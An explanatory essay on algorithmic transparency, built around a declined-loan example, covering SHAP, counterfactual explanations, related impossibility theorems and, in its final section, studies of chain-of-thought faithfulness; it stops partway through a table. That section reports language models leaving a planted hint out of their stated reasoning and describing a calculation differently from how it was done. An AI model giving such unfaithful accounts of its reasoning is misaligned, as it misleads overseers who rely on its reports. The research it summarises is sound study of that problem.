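# Algorithmic transparency in organisations: the limits of explanation and of layered disclosure

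## What is algorithmic transparency, and who asks for it?

Algorithmic transparency means showing that an organisation uses an algorithm, what the algorithm does, what went into building it and how it affects decisions. Banks use algorithms to decide who may borrow, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to rank patients and police forces to choose where to patrol. The people affected rarely see how the algorithms work, and sometimes don't know that one was involved.

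People who call for algorithmic transparency want different things. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2014), a US campaign group, defined it as the principle that organisations should make public the data processes that affect individuals. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic transparency?* gives a narrower definition, under which researchers should be able to study the algorithms of digital platforms and other companies. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) describes transparency as a multifaceted concept that various disciplines use.

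Demands for algorithmic transparency are older than the phrase and developed around computer records and loans. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare said that nobody should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, trace later campaigns against secret profiling to that principle. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, the US Congress gave refused borrowers the right, from March 1977, to a statement containing "the specific reasons" for the refusal. Congress also addressed statistical scoring, letting lenders use an "empirically derived credit system" that took age into account if the system was statistically sound and did not mark elderly applicants down for their age. It left room for litigants to obtain a lender's credit-granting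 standards through a court, so a judge might see much more than the applicant's letter contained.

Campaigners and regulators were using the phrase "algorithmic transparency" by the mid-2010s. Marc Rotenberg, the president of EPIC, used it at a forum in Tokyo in 2014, when he urged OECD countries to endorse the idea. Brill (2015), in *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, took up the subject as a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. A few weeks later Computerworld reported that the commission had set up a new office with algorithmic transparency among its topics. A 2016 article by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, on algorithms in the news media, often gets the credit for coining the phrase, but it brought an existing term into research on journalism.

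### One declined loan

A lender might use a model that consists of several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about an application (is the income above a certain figure? has the applicant missed a payment in the past two years?) that ends in a number. Software adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into an estimated chance of default. The lender declines anyone above 10%, so it declines an applicant whose estimate is 14%.

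The model produced the 14% estimate, which, if accurate, means that 86 out of every hundred such applicants would repay. Managers chose the 10% cutoff, presumably by weighing the interest on good loans against the losses on bad ones, and they could have chosen 15%. An applicant who asks "why did you turn me down?" is therefore asking about both a calculation and a business policy, and a lender that explains only the calculation leaves out the policy its managers chose.

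Four words that writers on this subject often use interchangeably come apart in this case.

Suppose the lender publishes everything: the code, all the trees, the cut-off. That is transparency, about as much of it as anyone could ask for, and the applicant may still have no idea what went wrong with the application. What the applicant lacks is an *explanation*, an account of why a system gave a particular output or of how it behaves in general. Now suppose instead that the lender keeps the model secret and sends a letter listing a short credit history and high card balances as the main reasons. The applicant has an explanation and almost no transparency. (Whether the letter reflects what in fact produced the 14% is a further matter.)

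*Interpretability* is how far a person can follow a model from inputs to output without a separate method to explain it. It is a property of the model itself, so a one-page scorecard that awards points for income and years in a job is interpretable even if the lender keeps it secret. A model that adds together the outputs of several hundred decision trees is not interpretable, although anyone can read a single tree.

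*Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for the decision and correct it if it was wrong. An ombudsman who can order a fresh decision gives the applicant some accountability, even if the ombudsman never examines the model. A lender could use the simple scorecard, publish it and write a clear letter to every refused applicant without having to answer to anyone for its decisions.

Usage in the field is looser than this. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give transparency a broad scope that covers models that score people, language models that write assessments and AI agents that carry out decisions on an operator's behalf. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report of a discussion in Singapore, separates transparency (openness about the whole system) from explainability (the "why" behind an outcome), but notes that some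 people count explainability as part of transparency. FinRegLab, which studies the use of technology in finance, defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present models and results, so the term overlaps with explanation. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the letters that American lenders send to refused applicants as bringing transparency to credit underwriting, though the letters contain explanations. This loose usage matters because an organisation asked for one of these things can supply another and declare the demand met.

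### Who wants to know what

At least seven parties have an interest in the declined loan.

| Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|
| The applicant | Which facts counted against them, whether those facts are correct, and what would change the outcome |
| The loan officer | Whether to rely on the 14% in this case, and what to tell the applicant |
| The lender's managers | Whether the model predicts defaults well enough to be worth using, and where it fails |
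| An auditor | How the lender built and tested the model, in enough detail to repeat the tests |
| The regulator | Whether the lender's decisions, taken together, comply with the law, including the law on discrimination |
| The public | Whether lending of this kind is fair, and whether anyone is checking |
| A competitor or fraudster | How to copy the model, or which answers on the form will get a loan through |

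Chen's roundtable report sorts a similar set of people into three groups. Users should get plain-language notice that AI is involved, the basics of the data and the model, its limits, and a way to complain. Deployers, the organisations that put a system into use, need much more detail from its developer. Regulators need evidence of compliance. The scheme is sensible, but in the loan case "users" covers both the loan officer and the applicant, whose positions are quite different. The officer sees many scores and can learn to notice when they look odd, while the applicant sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

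Cofone and Strandburg divide the audiences by what they would do with the information. They distinguish the people a system makes decisions about, the public, and commercial competitors. They conclude that disclosure need not be all or nothing, since each group has a use for different facts, but acknowledge that this is difficult because the groups overlap. Applicants and competitors are also members of the public, so whatever the lender publishes for the public reaches everyone in the table.

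Some of those who ask for transparency want the same information for opposite reasons. An honest applicant and a fraudster would both like to know how much card debt counts. Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" only for strategic behaviour that is bad for society and gets people outcomes they don't merit, and they exclude applicants who use what they learn to become more eligible. The same information could lead one applicant to pay off a card, which is not gaming by this definition, and another to move the balance to a relative's card for a week, which is. Problems of this kind are one reason organisations turn to layered disclosure, which gives everyone a short summary and puts more detail in further layers, some of them restricted.

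Giving each party the right facts is still not enough if none of them can use those facts critically. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom* (2018), argue that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. Several of the parties in the table are unlikely to provide one. The applicant has a motive to find fault but seldom has the skill, and cannot see anyone else's file. The competitor has the skill but no wish to help the applicant. Managers can see everything but may prefer not to find a problem. That leaves auditors, regulators, and any journalists and researchers who take an interest on the public's behalf.

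### Three reasons outsiders can't see in

In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the lack of technical knowledge among people trying to understand the system, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one source can leave the others in place.

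If a lender chooses to keep its model secret, a law or court order can compel it to publish the code or give an auditor confidential access. Most applicants can't read code, though, so they would still need an expert to translate it or read it for them. Even a data scientist who can read every line and follow any tree in the model can't hold several hundred trees in mind at once and say what they jointly do. Neither legal compulsion nor technical training removes that obstacle. The lender would have to use a simpler model or apply a separate method that summarises the complicated one, and either would lose some kind of accuracy.

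Selbst and Barocas added to Burrell's scheme a problem they call nonintuitiveness, which remains even when all three obstacles are gone. Suppose the data scientist does find an important rule, which raises the estimated risk of people who apply between midnight and four in the morning. Everyone can understand the rule, but nobody can tell just by thinking about it whether it picks out a real sign of financial trouble, an accident of the data, or shift workers. Selbst and Barocas describe patterns like this as neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, "but simply strange". A description of the model doesn't help here because it doesn't explain why the model has that rule.

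Writers on "black boxes" have mostly focused on complexity as the source of opacity. Cofone and Strandburg think this emphasis is overdone and focus on deliberate opacity instead. Even when nobody can trace how a model reaches a particular output, its owner can disclose what data it learned from, the main design choices, and how often it errs for different groups. Their opening example is Amazon, which built a machine-learning tool to screen CVs and found in testing that it put women at a disadvantage. Amazon could have told outsiders this in a sentence, however complicated the model was. The argument seems right for facts about a system as a whole, but it applies less to a single applicant who wants to know where a figure of 14% came from, because complexity is a real obstacle to answering that question.

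### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

Even if the lender overcomes all these obstacles, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that the applicant might be no better off. They find that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it, and that people with that knowledge can hold the system to account. They list ten limitations of this ideal, several of which closely fit the lender's case.

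The lender may release so much, by accident or on purpose, that nobody finds the part that matters. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them on hundreds of reams of paper, leaving individuals to do the reading. Full access may not help experts either. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, Ananny and Crawford write, engineers who could inspect the entire system could not say precisely where the problem arose. If the lender retrains its model every few months, the applicant may also be studying a version that is no longer in use. And if somebody does find a fault, publication gives nobody the power to make the lender fix it. Ananny and Crawford point to the data broker industry, which has so far resisted calls to open up.

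They would rather examine the people, institutions and habits that surround the code than the code itself. For the loan, that means asking who set the cut-off, where the credit data came from, and whether a loan officer may overrule the score.

Ananny and Crawford make a conceptual argument based on history and earlier scholarship. They did not measure whether disclosure changes what organisations do. Better disclosure would also resolve some of the ten limitations. For example, a lender can replace the reams of paper with a good summary. The limitation concerning power is harder to resolve, because a better summary would not give the applicant a way to overturn the decision.

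The usual reply concedes most of this but holds that disclosure is necessary, though not sufficient. Selbst and Barocas take that position on explanations, arguing that the law mostly concerns whether the basis of a decision is acceptable, and that nobody can judge a basis they know nothing about. In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023) describe writing public accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service. They ran into missing information, uncertainty and a shortage of resources, but still concluded that public understanding is necessary for democratic debate about such systems. They add, following the communication scholar Jonathan Obar, that access to information is of little use without tools for acting on it.

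Ananny and Crawford call looking inside a system "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", and the loan case partly supports them. A regulator who finds that the lender turns away creditworthy applicants from one group far more often than from another can act on those figures without examining any of the model's trees. But the regulator needs the figures, and applicants who want to dispute an automated refusal need to know that a model was involved. Some disclosure therefore seems indispensable, and the disagreement is over whether it has to include the model's inner workings.

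Drawing on work by Benedetta Brevini and Frank Pasquale, Bates and colleagues also report a contrasting worry that asking for transparency about a system can imply that the system is acceptable, even in settings such as criminal sentencing, where a ban might be better. Inspecting the model won't settle whether to ban it. Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The lender's documentation could include the reasons for its 10% cut-off, which the trees don't show.

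## Why is the output of a complex model hard to explain?

The applicant would not learn why the estimate was 14% from a printout of all the lender's trees, even though the calculation isn't especially long. With 300 trees that each apply up to six tests, an application goes through at most 1,800 tests. But income might be tested in half the trees, with a different threshold in each, and its effect in any one tree depends on the results of the other tests.

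An explanation therefore has to leave out nearly all of the calculation, and it is hard to do this without misleading anyone. The usual tool is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the fact without changing the model. For the loan, the two main kinds are feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, and counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision.

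### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The best-known feature attribution method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In the loan case, the payoff is the gap between this applicant's estimate and the average estimate.

Suppose a model has only two inputs, length of credit history and card balances. The software first works out what the model would produce if it had only some of the applicant's facts. For credit history alone, it keeps the applicant's own history, copies in card balances from other people in the data, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. This might give 9% with the history alone and 10% with the balances alone, compared with 14% with both and 6%, the model's average estimate, with neither.

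The software then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order. If history comes first, it adds 3 points (from 6% to 9%) and balances add the other 5. If balances come first, they add 4 points and history adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives history 3.5 points and balances 4.5. These sum to 8, the whole gap between 6% and 14%.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the general rule for a model with $d$ inputs as

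$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq [d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j,x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

Here $v(J,x)$ is the average output when the software fixes the inputs in group $J$ at the applicant's values and takes the rest from other people. The bracket is the change in that average when input $j$ is added to the group, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before $j$.

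With 20 inputs, there are already more than half a million groups to consider for each input, so the software needs shortcuts. An exact shortcut exists for trees, but for other models the software usually works from samples, which adds noise. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) computed SHAP values 20 times for one fixed neural network, changing only the sample of background cases. The order was unstable for 11% of the pairs of inputs with 50 background cases and for 4% with 200.

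### Searching for the nearest approval

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. A counterfactual is usually defined as the closest case that gets a different decision. To compute one, the lender first chooses a measure of distance, which means judging how many months of credit history count for as much as £1,000 of card debt. The software then alters the application and reruns the model to find the smallest change that brings the estimate down to 10%. The applicant might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if their card balances had been £2,300 lower.

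Checking every possible application would take too long, so practical tools try a limited number of candidates and return the best one they find. Günther and colleagues therefore distinguish *strong* counterfactuals, which are the closest cases with the opposite decision, from the *weak* ones that practical tools produce, which have the opposite decision but are not necessarily the closest.

### Three models that never disagree

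Suppose two credit agencies each report an applicant's card debt, and their figures always match in the lender's data. Call the figures $x_1$ and $x_2$, on a scale where the average is 0. The lender could train a model that uses $x_1$ as its risk score, one that uses $x_2$, or one that uses the mean of the two. The lender declines anyone who scores above 1. For each past applicant, all three models give the same score, so no test on past applicants could distinguish them.

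Now somebody applies with $x_1 = x_2 = 2$.

| Risk score | Result for this applicant | SHAP values for ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Nearest application that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2, declined | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| $x_2$ | 2, declined | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2, declined | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The SHAP values are calculated from the scores of the composite applicants. For the model that uses only $x_1$, keeping $x_1$ at 2 and replacing $x_2$ with other people's values leaves the score at 2. Keeping $x_2$ and replacing $x_1$ with other people's values gives an average score of 0. SHAP therefore attributes the whole score to $x_1$.

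The formula $3x_1 - 2x_2$ also gives 2 for this applicant and agrees with the other models on every real case, but it produces a stranger split, with SHAP values of (6, −4). A lender using it could truthfully report that the second agency's figure had *lowered* the applicant's risk. The SHAP values must sum to 2, but how that sum is divided depends on how the model treats people whose two figures differ, and there are no such people.

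Each pair of SHAP numbers correctly describes its own model. The lender can easily fix the practical problem in this case by reporting "card debt: 2" as a single item, because an applicant who pays the debt down will lower both figures together and get the loan under any of these formulas. Merging inputs is harder when they are related but distinct, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, because an applicant might be able to change one without the other.

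### Manipulation and disagreement

A dishonest lender could also exploit the composite applicants. In the example, anyone with two different debt figures must be a composite. A lender could build a model that applies one rule to real people and a harmless-looking rule to composites, and many of the runs behind the SHAP values would then reflect the harmless rule. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated attacks on SHAP and on LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of one application. Researchers were still working on defences years later, including *SHLIME* (2025), and outsiders find it hard to audit explanations after the fact.

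Even honest developers can get conflicting explanations of the same output from different respectable methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-one had encountered conflicting explanations. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy, a leading factor, counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

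Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on real data. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk records with seven inputs, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders when explaining a neural network. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty inputs. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

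Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. Suppose a model's estimate rises with card debt from 3% at zero to 16% at £8,000, then falls to 14% at £9,000 because the few people with balances that high happened to repay. The average estimate is 6%. For an applicant who owes £9,000, SHAP gives card debt a value of +8, since 14% is 8 points above average. A method that measures the slope of the curve at £9,000 gives a negative value, since a little more debt would lower the estimate. Both are right, because SHAP compares the applicant with everyone else, while the slope compares the applicant with someone almost identical. The second explanation in the bankruptcy case may also have been a correct answer to a different question, although the data scientist who described the case thought it was a reason to distrust the prediction.

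*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This proposal warrants caution because it changes the model for the sake of the explanation. Greater agreement would help a lender avoid giving conflicting explanations, but it wouldn't show that either method had answered a loan applicant's question.

### What a SHAP value lets a reader conclude

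The applicant with £9,000 of debt would probably take "+8 for card debt" as advice to pay some of it off, but paying off £1,000 would raise the estimate to 16%. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, a positive value does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the input makes no difference.

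Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem about attribution methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and if the model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would get on its own. The theorem also requires models flexible enough to bend freely away from the applicant's position, as neural networks are. Under these conditions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, so the value can't reveal the behaviour.

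Suppose a loan officer has a rule for reading SHAP values that is guaranteed to detect, at least 80% of the time, that more income would raise the model's output. Then for some models in which more income would lower the output, the same rule will wrongly report a rise at least 80% of the time. The rule therefore guarantees no better results than guessing "rise" at random 80% of the time.

The theorem covers only some models, which real training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, were close to random guessing when used to decide whether to raise or lower an input. Simpler methods that consider only inputs close to the applicant's could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. SHAP also gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time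 on a family of very simple curves with a single input, where the main theorem doesn't apply. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived cases, though these experiments are only indirect evidence about tree-based models, which lenders often use.

### When does an explanation narrow anything down?

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's behaviour that the decision alone did not. This is a more basic question than whether a reader can get one particular answer from the explanation.

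Their test starts from what the reader already knows, for instance that the model is a decision tree. Take all the trees that would give this applicant 14%. Then discard those whose SHAP values for this applicant differ from the reported ones. If the explanation was worth having, the remaining trees should be more limited in how they can treat other people. Formally, an explanation is *informative* if

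$$\Pr_{S}\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

where $S$ is a random sample of applicants, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ is the set of models that fit the decision, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is the set that fits both the decision and the explanation. With some probability, in other words, there must be a pattern of predictions for the sample that was possible before the explanation and impossible after it.

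This is a weak requirement, because an explanation can meet it without being helpful or even understandable. But ruling out a few models isn't enough to meet it. For example, telling someone that a decision tree's output stays the same under a tiny change in an applicant's income rules out trees with a threshold at exactly that income, but the remaining trees can still treat any sample of other applicants in any way.

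If a decision tree can have any depth, the SHAP values for one applicant don't rule out any pattern of predictions for the other people in a sample. Those values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around every other person in the sample and give each box any output, without changing the cases that determine the SHAP values. If the reader knows that the tree is at most three questions deep, the SHAP values do rule out some patterns, because such a tree has at most eight endpoints and can't fit a box around everyone.

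More surprisingly, SHAP also fails for models that just add up a separate effect for each input, if those effects can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP should do best on these models, since it recovers each input's contribution exactly. But if we know that an income of £31,250 added 2 points to the estimate, we still can't tell how much an income of £31,300 would add unless something stops the effect of income from jumping in between.

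A strong counterfactual is always informative, even for very complex models, because it guarantees that every application closer to the applicant's own than the one it describes would also fail. A weak counterfactual gives the decision for only one imaginary applicant, so it is uninformative for complex models. Günther and colleagues prove that where their negative results show one SHAP explanation or weak counterfactual to be uninformative, any finite number of them is uninformative too.

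Günther and colleagues say SHAP can still serve as a rule of thumb for exploring data or finding bugs. Their test counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty. A developer who has seen thousands of explanations may have good grounds for thinking some kinds of behaviour unlikely, but the theory doesn't yet measure likelihood.

Passing the test can also mean very little. The lender's 300 trees could be rewritten as a single tree, but it might be 1,800 questions deep, with as many as $2^{1800}$ possible endpoints. The proof for shallow trees applies only once applicants outnumber the possible endpoints, so a limit that high has no practical effect. The theorem gives only a pass or a fail, while an applicant needs to know *how much* an explanation narrows things down, a question Günther and colleagues leave to future work.

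### What happens when the lender retrains

All of this applies to a single fixed model, but lenders retrain their models. In the example of the two credit agencies, one version might rely on the first agency's figure and the next version on the second agency's.

Caraker and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem about rankings of inputs. They want a ranking to be *faithful* (it matches the importance each input has in the model), *stable* (it stays the same whichever version of the model the lender trains) and *complete* (it orders every pair of inputs). They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two inputs swap order of importance between versions of the model.

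The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put one agency's figure above the other, say $x_1$ above $x_2$, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every version. But for a version that relies on $x_2$, a faithful ranking needs the opposite order. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once, and the smallest compromise is to let the two inputs tie.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify, as part of a collection of 305 theorems. The main theorem requires only that the two opposite versions exist. Writing the wider theory in Lean exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions that informal review had missed.

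To see how often the assumption holds, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each, changing only the random seed, and called a dataset unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) ordered some pair of correlated inputs differently from the rest. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least twenty inputs but only 12 of the 34 with fewer. The true share may be higher, because 20 models are too few to catch many borderline cases.

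The lending results are more mixed. In a simulated lender with five related income inputs, 43.2% of 6,602 declined applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the researchers used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which a letter listing only "income" would have avoided. On real data from Lending Club, an American lender, no pair of inputs had an unstable order. Age and length of credit history were closely correlated, but age mattered about three times as much, so their order never changed.

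Caraker and colleagues open with an illustration in which income and the debt-to-income ratio swap places as the main reason for a credit refusal about half the time. In their own synthetic credit data, the two inputs swapped in only 8% of cases. Correlated inputs make a ranking unstable only if they also matter about equally.

Today's letter can still be true even though the theorem holds. An exact method gives the same ranking every time it explains a fixed model, and the instability appears only when the lender retrains the model or compares versions. An applicant who receives one letter may never notice it, but one who fixes the "main reason" and reapplies might.

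### Using a simple model from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations of complex models in high-stakes decisions. Günther and colleagues quote her as calling such explanations "misleading and often wrong". Rudin proposes using interpretable models instead, such as the one-page scorecard.

A simple model solves much of this problem for the loan. If the scorecard takes off 20 points for a credit history shorter than two years, the lender can explain the decision by stating that rule, and the applicant can work out what another year of history would do. There is no separate post-hoc explanation for the applicant to trust or for anyone to manipulate. Günther and colleagues also found that post-hoc methods that fail on complex models start to work on simple ones, where they are needed least.

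The main objection to using a simpler model is accuracy. Krishna and colleagues state the common view that complex models often predict better than simple ones, and a less accurate model would turn away more people who would have repaid, or approve more who wouldn't. A lender can measure the difference by training both kinds of model and comparing them on its past loans. A lender that has never done this has little basis for citing accuracy as its reason for using several hundred decision trees.

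Using a simple model doesn't remove instability, though. In the example with the two agencies, each model uses a single figure, yet they give different reasons for the same refusal. Caraker and colleagues make the same point about Lasso, a standard method for building short formulas, which tends to keep one input from a correlated group and give the others no weight. Another training run may keep a different input. An applicant refused by a simple model gets a true account of that model, but the next version may not resemble it.

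Simplicity is also a matter of degree. Even if a model only adds up one effect per input, the applicant can learn little from the effect at a single value when the lender lets it change sharply as the input changes. The lender has to show how the effect varies across the input's whole range or make it vary smoothly.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism but argues that the remedy assumed organisations still had a choice of model, whereas "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli suggests using the language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that experts can inspect, to reason from them. This is still a proposal, and Leonelli acknowledges that turning language into reliable inputs for the network is an unsolved problem. A lender that uses a language model only to read payslips could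 still make the decision with a scorecard, but not if it asks the model to assess the whole application. This doesn't settle whether the model can explain its own decisions.

### Publishing how stable an explanation is

A lender that keeps its complex model can add facts about how complex or how steady the model is to its explanations. Günther and colleagues recommend this because those facts make an explanation informative. For example, "Card debt added 4.5 points" is much more useful alongside a guarantee that the estimate can't move by more than half a point for each £500 of debt. However, the lender must be able to prove the guarantee, which may be difficult for a large collection of decision trees.

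Caraker and colleagues suggest wording a lender could use to disclose that retraining can change its explanations. The lender would state that certain inputs are correlated, that their order relative to each other changes between versions of the model, and how often it changes. It would also tell readers to treat those inputs as interchangeable. To find a more stable order, they average SHAP values over 25 or more separately trained models. In their simulated lender, this gave every declined applicant a stable main reason, with some income inputs tied.

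Averaging doesn't always work so well. Even with 25 models, one pair in a breast cancer dataset flipped about 30% of the time, and a pair of monthly bill amounts in Taiwanese credit card data flipped 16% of the time. A more basic objection is that only one model declined the applicant, while an average over 25 describes the models the lender might have used. That average could suit a regulator who wants to know what matters in this kind of lending. For an applicant asking why they were turned down, it is more stable but somewhat less faithful to the model that made the decision.

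Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a score that a developer could publish with an explanation. The score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance an explanation moves after a small, harmless change, such as slight noise in the data, a duplicated input or a retrained model. A score near 1 means the explanation barely changes. They report widespread failures by popular explanation methods on data including brain recordings, electricity demand and images.

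In the example of the two agencies, if retraining moves the SHAP values from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the straight-line distance is about 2.83 and the score is 0.26. If a lender switches from percentage points to fractions, which divides all the values by 100, the same swap scores 0.97. To be comparable, published scores would need a common scale or a measure of distance that ignores scale. An explanation that listed "income" for every applicant would also get a perfect score, whatever the model did. Sengupta and colleagues say that their index complements checks of faithfulness and does not replace them.

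Anyone who can run the model can use a simpler method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. If the lender wants to tell the applicant that paying off £2,300 would have been enough, it can rerun the application with that change, then with slightly larger and smaller ones, and then with small differences in income, to check that the model still approves it. This takes perhaps a few hundred runs and would reveal the trap at £9,000.

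Querying can't describe the model as a whole, because twenty inputs with ten possible values each make $10^{20}$ different applications, far too many to run. Querying also requires access to the model, which the applicant doesn't have. But it lets the lender check a specific piece of advice before sending it, and the advice will stay correct until the lender retrains the model or moves the cut-off.

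## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

A lender could also give the whole application to a language model, software that generates text, and instruct it to answer "approve" or "decline" with a reason. The reason would arrive in seconds and be easier to read than a list of SHAP values. The stated reason might be that debt repayments already take 45% of the applicant's income. That could be true and still have had nothing to do with the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility (an explanation looks coherent and understandable to people) from faithfulness. Fluent text is nearly always plausible, so a reader can't tell from how it reads whether it is faithful to how the model made the decision.

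### Reasoning, summaries and justifications

A language model generates text in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text before it. Many models generate a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If the working contains the sentence "repayments are 45% of income, above the 40% limit", that sentence is part of the text the model computes its decision from, so it can affect the outcome. It may also have no effect, because the model can still draw on the whole application.

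The lender may never see this reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive from its Claude models is always a summary, and that many of the models leave it out by default. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary. Developers who use Google's Gemini models get the reasoning in encrypted form with an optional summary, as Google's *Gemini thinking* explains. Withholding the full text makes a model harder to copy, but it also means the lender can't check the summary against the original.

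A justification requested afterwards is even further removed from the decision. When a loan officer asks the next day why the model declined an applicant, the model receives the application, the decision and the question, and generates text that fits all of them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model does this without any information about how it made the original prediction.

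*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from researchers who traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a memorised table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60, alongside a more ordinary calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but didn't mention the table.

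A lender can run a crude check by showing the model an application marked "declined" and asking for the reasons, then showing it the same application marked "approved" and asking again. If both replies are convincing, neither is good evidence of how the model decides.

### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot look up the true cause of a language model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

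Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint and questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA. Young (2026) reports their main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's detail was not evidence that it was complete.

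Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. The sixth reordered the options so that the target always came first.

The text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chain of thought in each case and judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. By this measure, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely correlated with faithfulness.

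DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints in this test, nearly double its earlier 39%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, and a chain of thought can't faithfully cite a hint that had no effect. This limitation matters most for the weakest of the five text hints, a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. That hint, which also had the lowest faithfulness rate, changed the answer in only 11% of runs, compared with 54% for a supposedly leaked answer key, so chance switches could make up a larger share of its cases.

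### One set of answers, three scores

Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A search for telltale phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases in which the search found nothing, the rate rose to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 alone to judge every case gave 69.7%.

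| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags attached to the question list C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
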